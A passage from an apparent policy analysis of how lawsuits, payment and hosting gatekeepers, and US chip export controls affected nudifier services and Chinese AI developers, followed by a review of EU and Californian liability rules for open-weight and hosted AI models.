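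She had already sued over the classmate's conduct. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that information is hard to get in such cases because people invoke their right not to incriminate themselves. A service's users may therefore be easy to find but of little help in tracing its operators. Vogt also thinks existing law, including product liability, covers ClothOff itself. The main obstacle is serving the defendants.

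American courts differ on how readily they let plaintiffs serve foreign defendants by email. One federal court in New Jersey refused one such request and granted another after the plaintiffs offered evidence that the defendant was likely to receive the message, Fox Rothschild reports. Defendants can also challenge service by email later. When the owner of the "Baby Shark" trademarks emailed court papers to dozens of sellers based in China, most did not respond, and the court entered default judgments against many of them. Two appeared and contested the use of email, as Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi* explains. A plaintiff who serves by email may therefore win a judgment, only to lose it if the defendant appears.

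### What the judgments achieved

Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop running nudifiers permanently. By then, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Eight months later the number had risen only to 11, which Chiu qualified with "at least in California". A site that blocks Californian visitors can still serve people elsewhere, and anyone in California who uses a virtual private network.

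The city received the $100,000 as a penalty, and the women and girls in the pictures received none of it. Chiu told Mantzarlis that victims have had almost no success in court, partly because it is nearly impossible to work out which website produced an image. Ramakrishnan expects this problem of proof with downloaded models, but it also arises with hosted ones, where server logs help a victim only if a court can order the company to hand them over.

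The lawsuit seems to have had little effect on ClothOff. *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* (Belanger, 2025) reports that a former employee told the German magazine Der Spiegel that ClothOff's operators "seem unimpressed by the lawsuit". The service was reportedly planning to expand around the world. One former employee's account is weak evidence of what the owners thought, but ClothOff remained available on the web and through the messaging service Telegram after the big app stores had removed it.

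In October 2025, without waiting for a trial, Italy's data protection authority ordered the British Virgin Islands company that runs ClothOff to stop processing Italian users' data (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). It found that ClothOff did not effectively keep out minors or photographs of children, and that the word "Fake" it printed on images was barely visible. The order establishes that the service broke European law. But the company has no known assets in Italy, so the order's effect depends on the company cooperating or other businesses cutting it off.

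### The businesses a nudifier depends on

A nudifier needs customers, payments, a web address and computers with powerful chips, and it gets most of these from companies that courts can reach. ClothOff's users could sign in with Google, Apple, Discord or X accounts and, according to the San Francisco complaint, pay through PayPal, Apple Pay, Cash App or Venmo. These companies are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, and several are very easy to sue.

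They can also reveal who the operators are. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reports that Chiu's office traced the first ten sites partly by contacting the search and payment companies they used. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Fortune (2024) that even a default judgment against an absent foreign owner could lead to orders affecting domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors, which would in effect close the site.

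Domain registrars sell web addresses, and registries maintain the master list for each ending, such as .com. Some cooperated with San Francisco without an order. Federal authorities went further in June 2026 and seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two sites that published sexual deepfakes of famous women. According to the US Department of Justice, a judge issued the warrant under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent. National Law Review's *Deepfake Site Taken Down by DOJ + DHS* (2026) says Italian police supplied the tip, and Hoodline's *DOJ Seizes Deepfake Porn Domains in International Takedown* (2026) reports an arrest in Nice. An American company runs the .com registry, so the warrant worked wherever the servers were. An arrest is much harder for operators to recover from than the loss of an address, since they can register a new one under another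 ending, as kino.to's successor did.

Removing apps from app stores has been slower. Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found more than 100 nudifiers in Apple's and Google's stores in January 2026, and each company then removed more than two dozen. The group's later report, *Dangerous by Design*, led Apple to remove 15 more and Google seven. In July San Francisco demanded that the two companies drop another 13, most of which advertised themselves as face-swapping tools. According to TechSpot, the city accused the companies of aiding and abetting illegal sales because they host the apps, process the payments and take a commission. The commission strengthens the city's case. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for aiding terrorists who had used their services like anyone else, but an app store approves each app and earns money from its sales.

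Payment firms can do the most damage to a for-profit business. They also have a legal reason to be careful, because in 2022 a California judge let a claim against Visa proceed over payments to Pornhub's owner. Many refuse to serve nudifiers, so ClothOff's network disguised what it was selling. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that the network had tried to exploit PayPal, Stripe, Shopify, Patreon and others, and that an account on a video-game marketplace was selling ClothOff's tokens. The service also accepts cryptocurrency, so a payment ban makes buying harder but not impossible, and probably deters casual customers more than determined ones.

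Cloud hosts supply the computers these services run on. Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed permanently in May 2025, which its operators blamed on the loss of a critical service provider and of the site's data. Nudifiers can look for another host, but image models need chips that not every host offers. Nudifiers are also harder to spot among a host's customers than in an app store, because a company that rents out chips may not know what runs on them. This problem matters for export controls too.

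Importers are the least useful of these parties for claims over online services. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a person injured by a product from outside the EU claim against its importer. That works well for a robot or a toy with a model inside, but there may be no importer when someone in Milan opens a foreign website.

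### Civitai and Hugging Face

Payment firms also changed the behaviour of a company that had never tried to hide. Civitai is an American website where people share image models, including small add-on files that let a general model draw a particular person. In May 2025 it banned models of real people. Civitai said it had to do this to satisfy payment companies, and also mentioned new laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act. Liability may partly explain the payment companies' caution, but their demands were the immediate cause of the ban.

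The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Civitai's users had then copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a much larger American site for sharing AI models. As after the raid on kino.to, users had only switched from one central host to another. Both hosts were in the United States, so a court could order Hugging Face to remove the files as easily as it could have ordered Civitai. Neither company could delete the copies on users' own computers, so the models could reappear within weeks.

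Nudifiers rely on published weights. According to the San Francisco complaint, they adapted open image models, but the city sued the website operators, not the models' developers. Open weights made these services cheap to start, but the evidence does not suggest that anyone published those models to escape liability for nudifiers.

### Did liability drive these services abroad?

A service that left a country because of a lawsuit should have been based there before the suit. ClothOff's alleged operators live in Belarus, and nothing in the two American complaints suggests that they moved there. Bellingcat described the network's false fronts in February 2024, six months before San Francisco sued. The fronts were meant mainly to deceive payment and online companies that banned this kind of content. The owners may have registered the company in the British Virgin Islands because they expected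 to be sued, much as Kazaa's owners had used Vanuatu, but that would not explain where they built the service.

The American defendants did not leave the country either. Briver was still registered in New Mexico when the city sued it. New Mexico does not require such companies to name their owners in public filings, so an operator can get some anonymity without going offshore.

Large companies with American customers have more to lose by leaving. Minnesota has banned companies from offering AI tools that let users create fake nudes of real people, and Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the law. Judge Donovan Frank refused in September 2026, even though the US Justice Department had supported xAI (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). Smaller operators also face federal pressure. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission warned 12 nudifier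 websites that they had to give victims a way to request the removal of images (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply*, 2026). If any of the 12 now moves abroad, the date of the warning will make the cause easier to identify than it is for ClothOff.

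## Export controls and where AI development moved, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. No liability rule has put AI developers under comparable pressure, because a company can survive losing lawsuits if it can pay the damages, but it can't train a large model without chips. If legal pressure tends to push AI development into decentralised forms, Chinese developers had the strongest reason to adopt them. They found several ways round the controls, but almost all of these still needed large data centres.

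### Four years of chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules. BIS wanted to keep certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from developing advanced AI for weapons and surveillance, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

| Date | What the rule did | Main legal route left open |
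|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China | Buying through subsidiaries in other countries |
| October 2023 | Covered more chips and countries, and any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated | Renting chips that another company owned |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment | Renting |
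| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: required licences worldwide for chips and for some model weights | Renting, since BIS never enforced the rule |
| January 2026 | Replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 | Buying H200s under licence, and renting |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Renting small amounts, and Chinese-made chips |

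The January 2026 change did not reopen the market. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists strict conditions on sales, including testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips remotely. Washington takes 25% of the revenue, and Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

For most of this period, US export controls depended on where a chip went and who owned it. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy one, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chip and let a customer in Shenzhen use it remotely. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to rented computing, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*.

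The government itself also caused confusion when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes how this created an opening for sales to Chinese companies outside China. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that such sales still needed a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that this requirement had been in force since 2023. Nobody has established how many chips sellers shipped between the two announcements.

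BIS closed most of the rental route on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites, because linked data centres count as one. Those already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

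The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre (Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*).

### Stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese chips

Rumours of the October 2022 rule gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips, and in November 2026 they hurried to reserve computing power before the next rule, as The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports. A stockpile only delays the effect of the controls, because newer chips soon leave it poorly suited to competing at the frontier.

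Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of that, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the low end of the range is much better supported than the middle.

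Individual cases are small by comparison. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up in 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's middle estimate.

The allegations also involve leading developers. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. Another set of documents shows Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes them (Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, that would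 be 256 chips, too few to explain how Moonshot trains its largest models.

Of China's sources of AI chips, domestic production is the one Washington can do least about. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese-made chips will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Their share would rise even with flat output if Nvidia's legal sales disappeared, so production capacity is a better measure of supply. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Output of finished AI chips may grow more slowly, because they also need the high-bandwidth memory that the United States restricted in 2024.

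American controls are only part of the reason for this growth. The Chinese government has also promoted domestic chips and, according to Tom's Hardware, banned foreign ones from state-funded data centres. Beijing might well have wanted its own chip industry even without the controls, but it would have found it harder to persuade companies to buy slower chips while they could still get Nvidia's.

### Cheaper training and copied answers

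A developer with few chips can also try to get more out of each one. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the standard example. According to Gomes, DeepSeek was under severe hardware restrictions and claimed that R1 rivalled leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. Z.AI makes a similar claim for GLM-5.4, released in November 2026. The company says the model, which has 750 billion parameters (weights), matches models three or four times its size.

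It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because developers everywhere try to make training cheaper, including those with plenty of chips. The smuggling allegations add to the uncertainty, since a company that hides some of its chips will look more efficient than it is.

Another way to save computing power is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated methods for distilling American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But distillation makes the developer depend on hosted models that OpenAI and Anthropic control. Both companies have been blocking the practice, and their safeguards partly explain why Z.AI missed its November date for a larger model, GLM-5.5, according to an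 unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Renting chips in other countries

Renting abroad was legal and easy on a large scale. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres in 2025. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Even if each B200 were no faster than an H100, the order would be nearly 20 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Many Chinese customers signed contracts for five to seven years, so they did not see renting as a stopgap.

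One arrangement did look like the blockchain projects described earlier. *Chinese Firms Bypass US Sanctions to Secure Nvidia H100 AI Compute* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes Chinese companies renting more than 300 servers in Brisbane through anonymous middlemen, using smart contracts and cryptocurrency payments. The payments may have been hard to trace, but the servers were in a building that police in Australia, an American ally, could have visited.

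Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent are rough. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China owns computing power equal to less than 5% of the American total and calculates that renting could increase China's supply by more than 60%. The second figure is a estimate of what is possible, not a count of actual contracts. Because China owns so little, renting about 3% of American computing power would be enough to produce that increase.

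ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though its analyst complained about the amount of guesswork involved. A second estimate for ChinaTalk, which started from demand, reached almost the same figure, but its analyst warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

None of these routes gave Chinese developers enough computing power. They were already limiting customers' use of their services in 2024 (Lim (2024), *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*). In November 2026, DeepSeek capped daily use for people who did not pay and cut off their longest conversations (Lim (2026), *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). By one estimate, OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry (Understanding AI, *A big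 lesson of my China visit*).

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. If computing power is the main limit on its releases, at least half of that power must come from abroad. The forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete cut-off, which the November rule does not impose. Still, it suggests that Moonshot knows of no equally good alternative. Networks of volunteers' computers have been available for years, and if they could replace a rented data centre, Moonshot would not expect its releases to take twice as long.

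Intermediaries have moved quickly. Before the November rule, Nvidia told cloud companies abroad that at least 51% of their business had to come from customers outside China (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). Within a week of the rule, Malaysia advised its data centres to stop serving seven companies on an American blacklist (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026).

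Data centres in Asia also began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). The hourly price of renting a B300 fell by only 7% in the weeks after the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. If it falls no further, most owners can drop their Chinese customers at little cost, which makes them more willing to obey the rules. The payment companies that refused to serve nudifiers were in a similar position, since they lost very little business by doing so.

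### Did the controls make Chinese laboratories publish weights?

Many of China's best-known models have open weights. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that tighter export controls encouraged the development of Chinese chips and efficient models, and contributed to the recent boom in open releases.

The release dates don't support a simple claim that export controls pushed Chinese developers to publish model weights. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, and Tsinghua University released the weights of GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the first controls. Alibaba published its first Qwen models in August 2023, and DeepSeek published its first models that November. Both releases followed the controls, but they also followed Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023. The controls didn't limit Meta's chip purchases, so developers with and without restricted access to chips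 were publishing weights at about the same time. Moonshot kept its main models closed until 2025 and published Kimi K2 that July, nearly three years after the first controls but only six months after DeepSeek's success with R1. DeepSeek's example is therefore a more likely trigger for that release than the controls.

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called publishing more a cultural choice than a commercial one. He said it helped to attract talented people, and he thought secrecy would not hold off competitors for long. He also said that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money, but he did not give the export controls as a reason for publishing.

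Commercial motives explain much of the rest. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a free model that attracts developers to its cloud can pay for itself. For newer companies, publishing models is a cheap way to win users abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China.

Chip shortages could still have made publishing more attractive by reducing what a developer could earn from hosting. In the invented example of a developer choosing how to release its model, hosting brought in $60 million and publishing $15 million. If the developer had too few chips to serve its customers and hosting revenue fell below $15 million, publishing would be the better choice even without the threat of a lawsuit, because other companies could run the model on their own chips. The rationing of 2024 and 2026 fits this explanation. So does ByteDance's decision to keep its main models closed through 2025, since it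 rented a lot of computing capacity abroad. But ByteDance also had one of China's most popular chatbots, which gave it more hosting revenue to protect, so its decision doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

The controls thus did not start the Chinese practice of publishing weights, though they may have made it easier to continue. Publishing also did not help companies get round the controls, because a company needs the same chips to train a model whether or not it publishes the weights.

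### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which treated open and closed weights differently. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 trusted countries or territories, such as Japan or the United Kingdom.

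Published weights needed no licence. A developer might have to apply for a licence, and expect a refusal, to keep a closed model on one secure server in Brazil, but it could publish the same model online for anyone there to download. BIS exempted published weights because it knew of no open model above the threshold, judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed their risks "for now".

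Two further provisions favoured open models:

- A developer could take published weights and train them further without needing a licence, as long as the extra training stayed below 25% of the original amount or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whichever was higher.
- The rule did not cover a closed model that was less capable than the best open one. If a laboratory in any country published a stronger model, closed models up to that level would need no licence either.

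The second provision made sense because restricting a model achieves little when a better one is freely available. But it also meant that DeepSeek could have loosened American controls on American companies by publishing a good enough model.

This exemption resembles the one that made publishing worthwhile in the invented example, but it would probably have changed few decisions. The rule put no new restrictions on customers abroad who used a model through an app or programming interface, so a developer could keep its weights in the United States and sell access to most of the world. Companies based in the United States or another trusted country could also store weights in most other countries without a licence if they met certain security requirements. Publishing the weights would have exempted them from those requirements, but it would also have meant giving the model away.

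Developers never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Industry and allied governments had protested mainly about the rule's effects abroad. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. The Diffusion Rule is a good example of how a law can favour publishing by accident, but it provides no evidence of how developers would respond.

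### The June 2026 withdrawal

In 2026 the government found another way to apply export controls to a finished model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

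The order worked because Anthropic hosted its models and could switch them off within hours, then on again 19 days later. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have recalled them. Other developers could conclude that hosting makes a model easier for the government to stop, which is a reason, unrelated to liability, to publish weights.

Nobody appears to have published figures on whether users turned to open models when this leading model was withdrawn. The obvious substitutes, Anthropic's older models and models from OpenAI and Google, were all hosted. In an earlier shutdown, the raid on kino.to, most displaced users went to similar websites. Comparing the use of open models before 12 June, during the 19-day withdrawal and after 1 July would help show whether users switched. A rise that began on 12 June and disappeared in July would point to the withdrawal as the cause, while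 a lasting rise could also come from a good open model released around the same time.

Gomes predicts that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative will push people towards AI that nobody monitors. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people ignore their employer's rules, but public AI tools include hosted chatbots whose providers keep logs, so their use isn't necessarily unmonitored. He also notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. That count doesn't show how many people use the models, or whether any users came from a restricted service.

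### From export controls to liability

Export controls deny a developer the chips it needs, however careful it is. Moonshot can't get a licence for B300s by testing its models more thoroughly. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, and the developer can reduce what it is likely to pay by taking more care or buying insurance. A developer facing liability therefore has more ways to respond without avoiding the law than a Chinese laboratory facing export controls. If four years of export controls produced no frontier model trained on scattered volunteers' computers, liability alone is unlikely to produce one.

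Renting chips abroad also works much better against export controls than against lawsuits. It worked for Tencent because the export rules depended on where the chips were and who owned them, whereas liability usually depends on who caused the harm and who suffered it. If an American developer trained its model in Malaysia and sold it in California, an injured Californian could sue it just as easily as before. To escape liability, the developer would also have to move its assets and give up its American customers, who are the reason most developers would want to be in the market.

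Gatekeepers are useful in both cases, but at different stages. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip controls alone can't show who uses a chip after its sale. Cloud companies, however, already keep billing records of which customers used which chips and for how long. These records could help a court establish who trained a model, but they would be less useful for showing which model a criminal used, particularly if the criminal ran a small open model on a home computer.

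The two policies also affect different people. Export controls target foreigners, whom American law otherwise struggles to reach, by restricting the companies that supply them. Liability mainly affects developers with assets a court can seize, so American companies would bear most of the cost of an American rule. If they raised prices or withdrew features, some customers might switch to Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have few assets in the United States. Development would then shift towards less accountable companies even if no American developer published weights or moved abroad. Victims could still sue an American business that hosted the Chinese model or built a product on it, provided the law held that business responsible.

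## Liability rules for AI developers, 2022 to 2026

When an open-weight model harms someone, the victim may be able to sue the company that published it, the business that built a product on it, or nobody, depending on the liability rule. Between 2022 and 2026, European and American legislators wrote several new rules for AI and abandoned others, while American courts began applying much older law to chatbots.

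Many of the new laws require a developer to test its models, publish a safety plan or report accidents, rather than compensate people for harm. Regulators can fine a developer that doesn't comply, even if nobody was hurt, and victims receive nothing from the fine. A developer that publishes its weights to avoid paying victims may still have to file the same reports.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

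The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, covers products that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats AI companies as manufacturers and software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, so hosted and published models are initially treated the same.

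Courts have not yet considered whether the directive covers model weights published on their own. The directive does not cover information, such as "the mere source code of software", and a developer that had published only weights could argue that a list of numbers is information too. But weights are probably better seen as part of a program, since their only purpose is to determine how it behaves.

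Claimants have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a disclaimer in the licence does not protect the manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including diagnosed psychological harm), damage to property they don't use purely for work, and loss of private data. These rules suit a case about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. They are much less useful for the cyberattack that worries Ramakrishnan, because a company whose systems the attacker wrecked could not claim.

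### The exemption for non-commercial software

The directive exempts free and open-source software whose makers develop or supply it non-commercially. A free release still counts as commercial if the developer collects personal data in return, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or its compatibility with other programs. Giving a product away as part of a sponsoring campaign is also commercial. A university that uploads a model to a public repository is probably exempt, but Alibaba probably isn't, because its free models help bring customers to its cloud business. The licence must also leave everyone free to run, change and share the software, so software whose licence bans particular uses, as Meta's does, may not qualify.

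In the invented example of a developer choosing how to release its model, an exemption made publishing worthwhile because the developer could still earn $15 million from consulting. Under the directive, that income might well make the release commercial, and the developer would then lose its exemption. The directive is therefore least likely to exempt the companies that would gain most from publishing.

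Even when a developer is exempt, victims may have someone else to sue. A company that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. A company that substantially modifies a model and supplies it commercially is also liable, unless it proves that the damage came from a part it did not change. The exemption leaves a gap only where no business is involved between the developer and the harm, for example when a teenager downloads a model from a university's page and runs it at home.

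### Control over updates

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software it still controls, or from the lack of a safety update that was within its control. This is a control test, and it puts hosted models at a disadvantage in several ways:

- The provider is liable for faults that its later updates introduce.
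- A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. For a hosted model, that includes anything scientists learn while the provider still controls it.
- Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial update starts a new ten-year period.

Developers who publish a model's weights to avoid liability, much as Napster's successors removed the server, may still be liable under the directive. It defines control to include the ability to supply updates, whether or not the manufacturer uses it. A company that can post a corrected model on the same web page arguably keeps that ability, although it isn't responsible for users who fail to install the correction. The defence for defects that arise after release also doesn't apply if the model was already unsafe on the day of its release.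 A court might decide that safeguards any user can easily remove were a defect from the start.

The new directive's starting date gives a small, one-off advantage to developers who released weights early. Weights that first reached the EU market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, whereas a hosted model comes under the new directive as soon as its provider substantially modifies it. This assumes that courts will count the first upload, rather than each later download, as placing the weights on the market.

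For products from outside the EU, a victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's appointed representative in Europe. If the victim can't identify a responsible business in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that lead the average consumer to believe they supply the product themselves or control the trader who does. An app store that sells a foreign chatbot could be covered. A site that hosts free downloads under their developers' names is less likely to be, since the rule concerns platforms where consumers make contracts with traders.

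The directive also makes some facts easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. These rules would help a victim who knows which model was involved much more than one who can't tell whether the criminal used a model from Meta, Alibaba or someone else.

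### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the AI Act

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as negligence. If a victim proved that a developer had broken a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output. But the victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, so the proposal would not have helped people who could not identify the model either. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

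The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties backed by fines but does not make developers liable to victims. Axios reported in August 2026 that enforcement had begun, but that the more consequential rules for high-risk systems were still to come. The Act contains two exemptions for open releases. The first covers AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, are used in a prohibited way or come under the Act's transparency rules, which cover chatbots and deepfakes. The second excuses developers of general-purpose models from keeping certain technical documents if they publish the weights and basic information about the model under such a licence. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

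The exemption from documentation does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk, so frontier developers gain little from the exemption by publishing their models. For smaller developers, it could slightly reduce liability as well as paperwork, because it leaves them with fewer rules to break. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

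### SB 1047 from draft to veto

California came close to enacting a law that covered both duties and liability. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in February 2024. It aimed to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The version the Legislature passed in late August was much easier on open-weight developers than the April draft.

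| Provision | April 2024 draft | Version passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or similar expected performance | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million |
| Shutdown duty | All copies and derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Training, and any copies or derivatives the developer controls |
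| Fine-tuning by others | Any modified copy counted as a derivative, however extensive the changes | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new model with a new developer |
| Way out of the main duties | An exemption if the developer could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities | None |

The shutdown duty in the April draft was the hardest for open-weight developers to meet. The draft defined "person" as any individual or organisation, so the duty could be read as covering copies on strangers' computers, which a developer cannot switch off once the weights are public. A developer could avoid the duty only by qualifying for the exemption, which required it to consider what outside experts could make the model do after fine-tuning it.

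Legislators amended the bill five times between early June and late August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). One draft, recorded by the California Legislature, softened the test for the exemption. Developers would no longer have to reasonably exclude the possibility of a dangerous capability, only provide "reasonable assurance" against it. A California State Assembly committee later proposed removing the exemption and adding independent audits.

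The final bill limited the shutdown duty, but not the duty of care, to copies "controlled by a developer". Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a catastrophe, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The developer also had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace harm back to the model, as far as that was reasonably possible. The tracing duty addressed the problem of proof that Ramakrishnan describes, but it would have been much harder to meet for copies running on other people's computers.

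The fine-tuning threshold determined who was responsible for a modified copy. Someone who spent enough on fine-tuning became the developer of a new model, with all a developer's duties. Below the threshold, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible. But read literally, the final bill's definition of a fine-tuned derivative covered only copies whose fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove a model's safeguards. A court might have ignored this error, since the bill elsewhere required developers to test for that kind of change.

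Only the state's attorney general could sue under the bill, for damages as well as penalties. The penalty for a violation that hurt someone, or threatened to do so imminently, was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and at 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The bill also addressed subsidiaries with too little money to pay a judgment, like those oil companies set up after the Exxon Valdez spill. The court had to hold a group of companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would hinder the recovery of damages or penalties.

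### Did SB 1047 favour closed models?

Opponents said that it did. Their obvious target was the shutdown duty, but they also objected to making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Jeremy Howard predicted that only companies with well-funded legal teams would survive such a rule. Ramakrishnan cites a June 2024 post by Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, as an argument that only particular applications should give rise to liability, not the general models underneath them.

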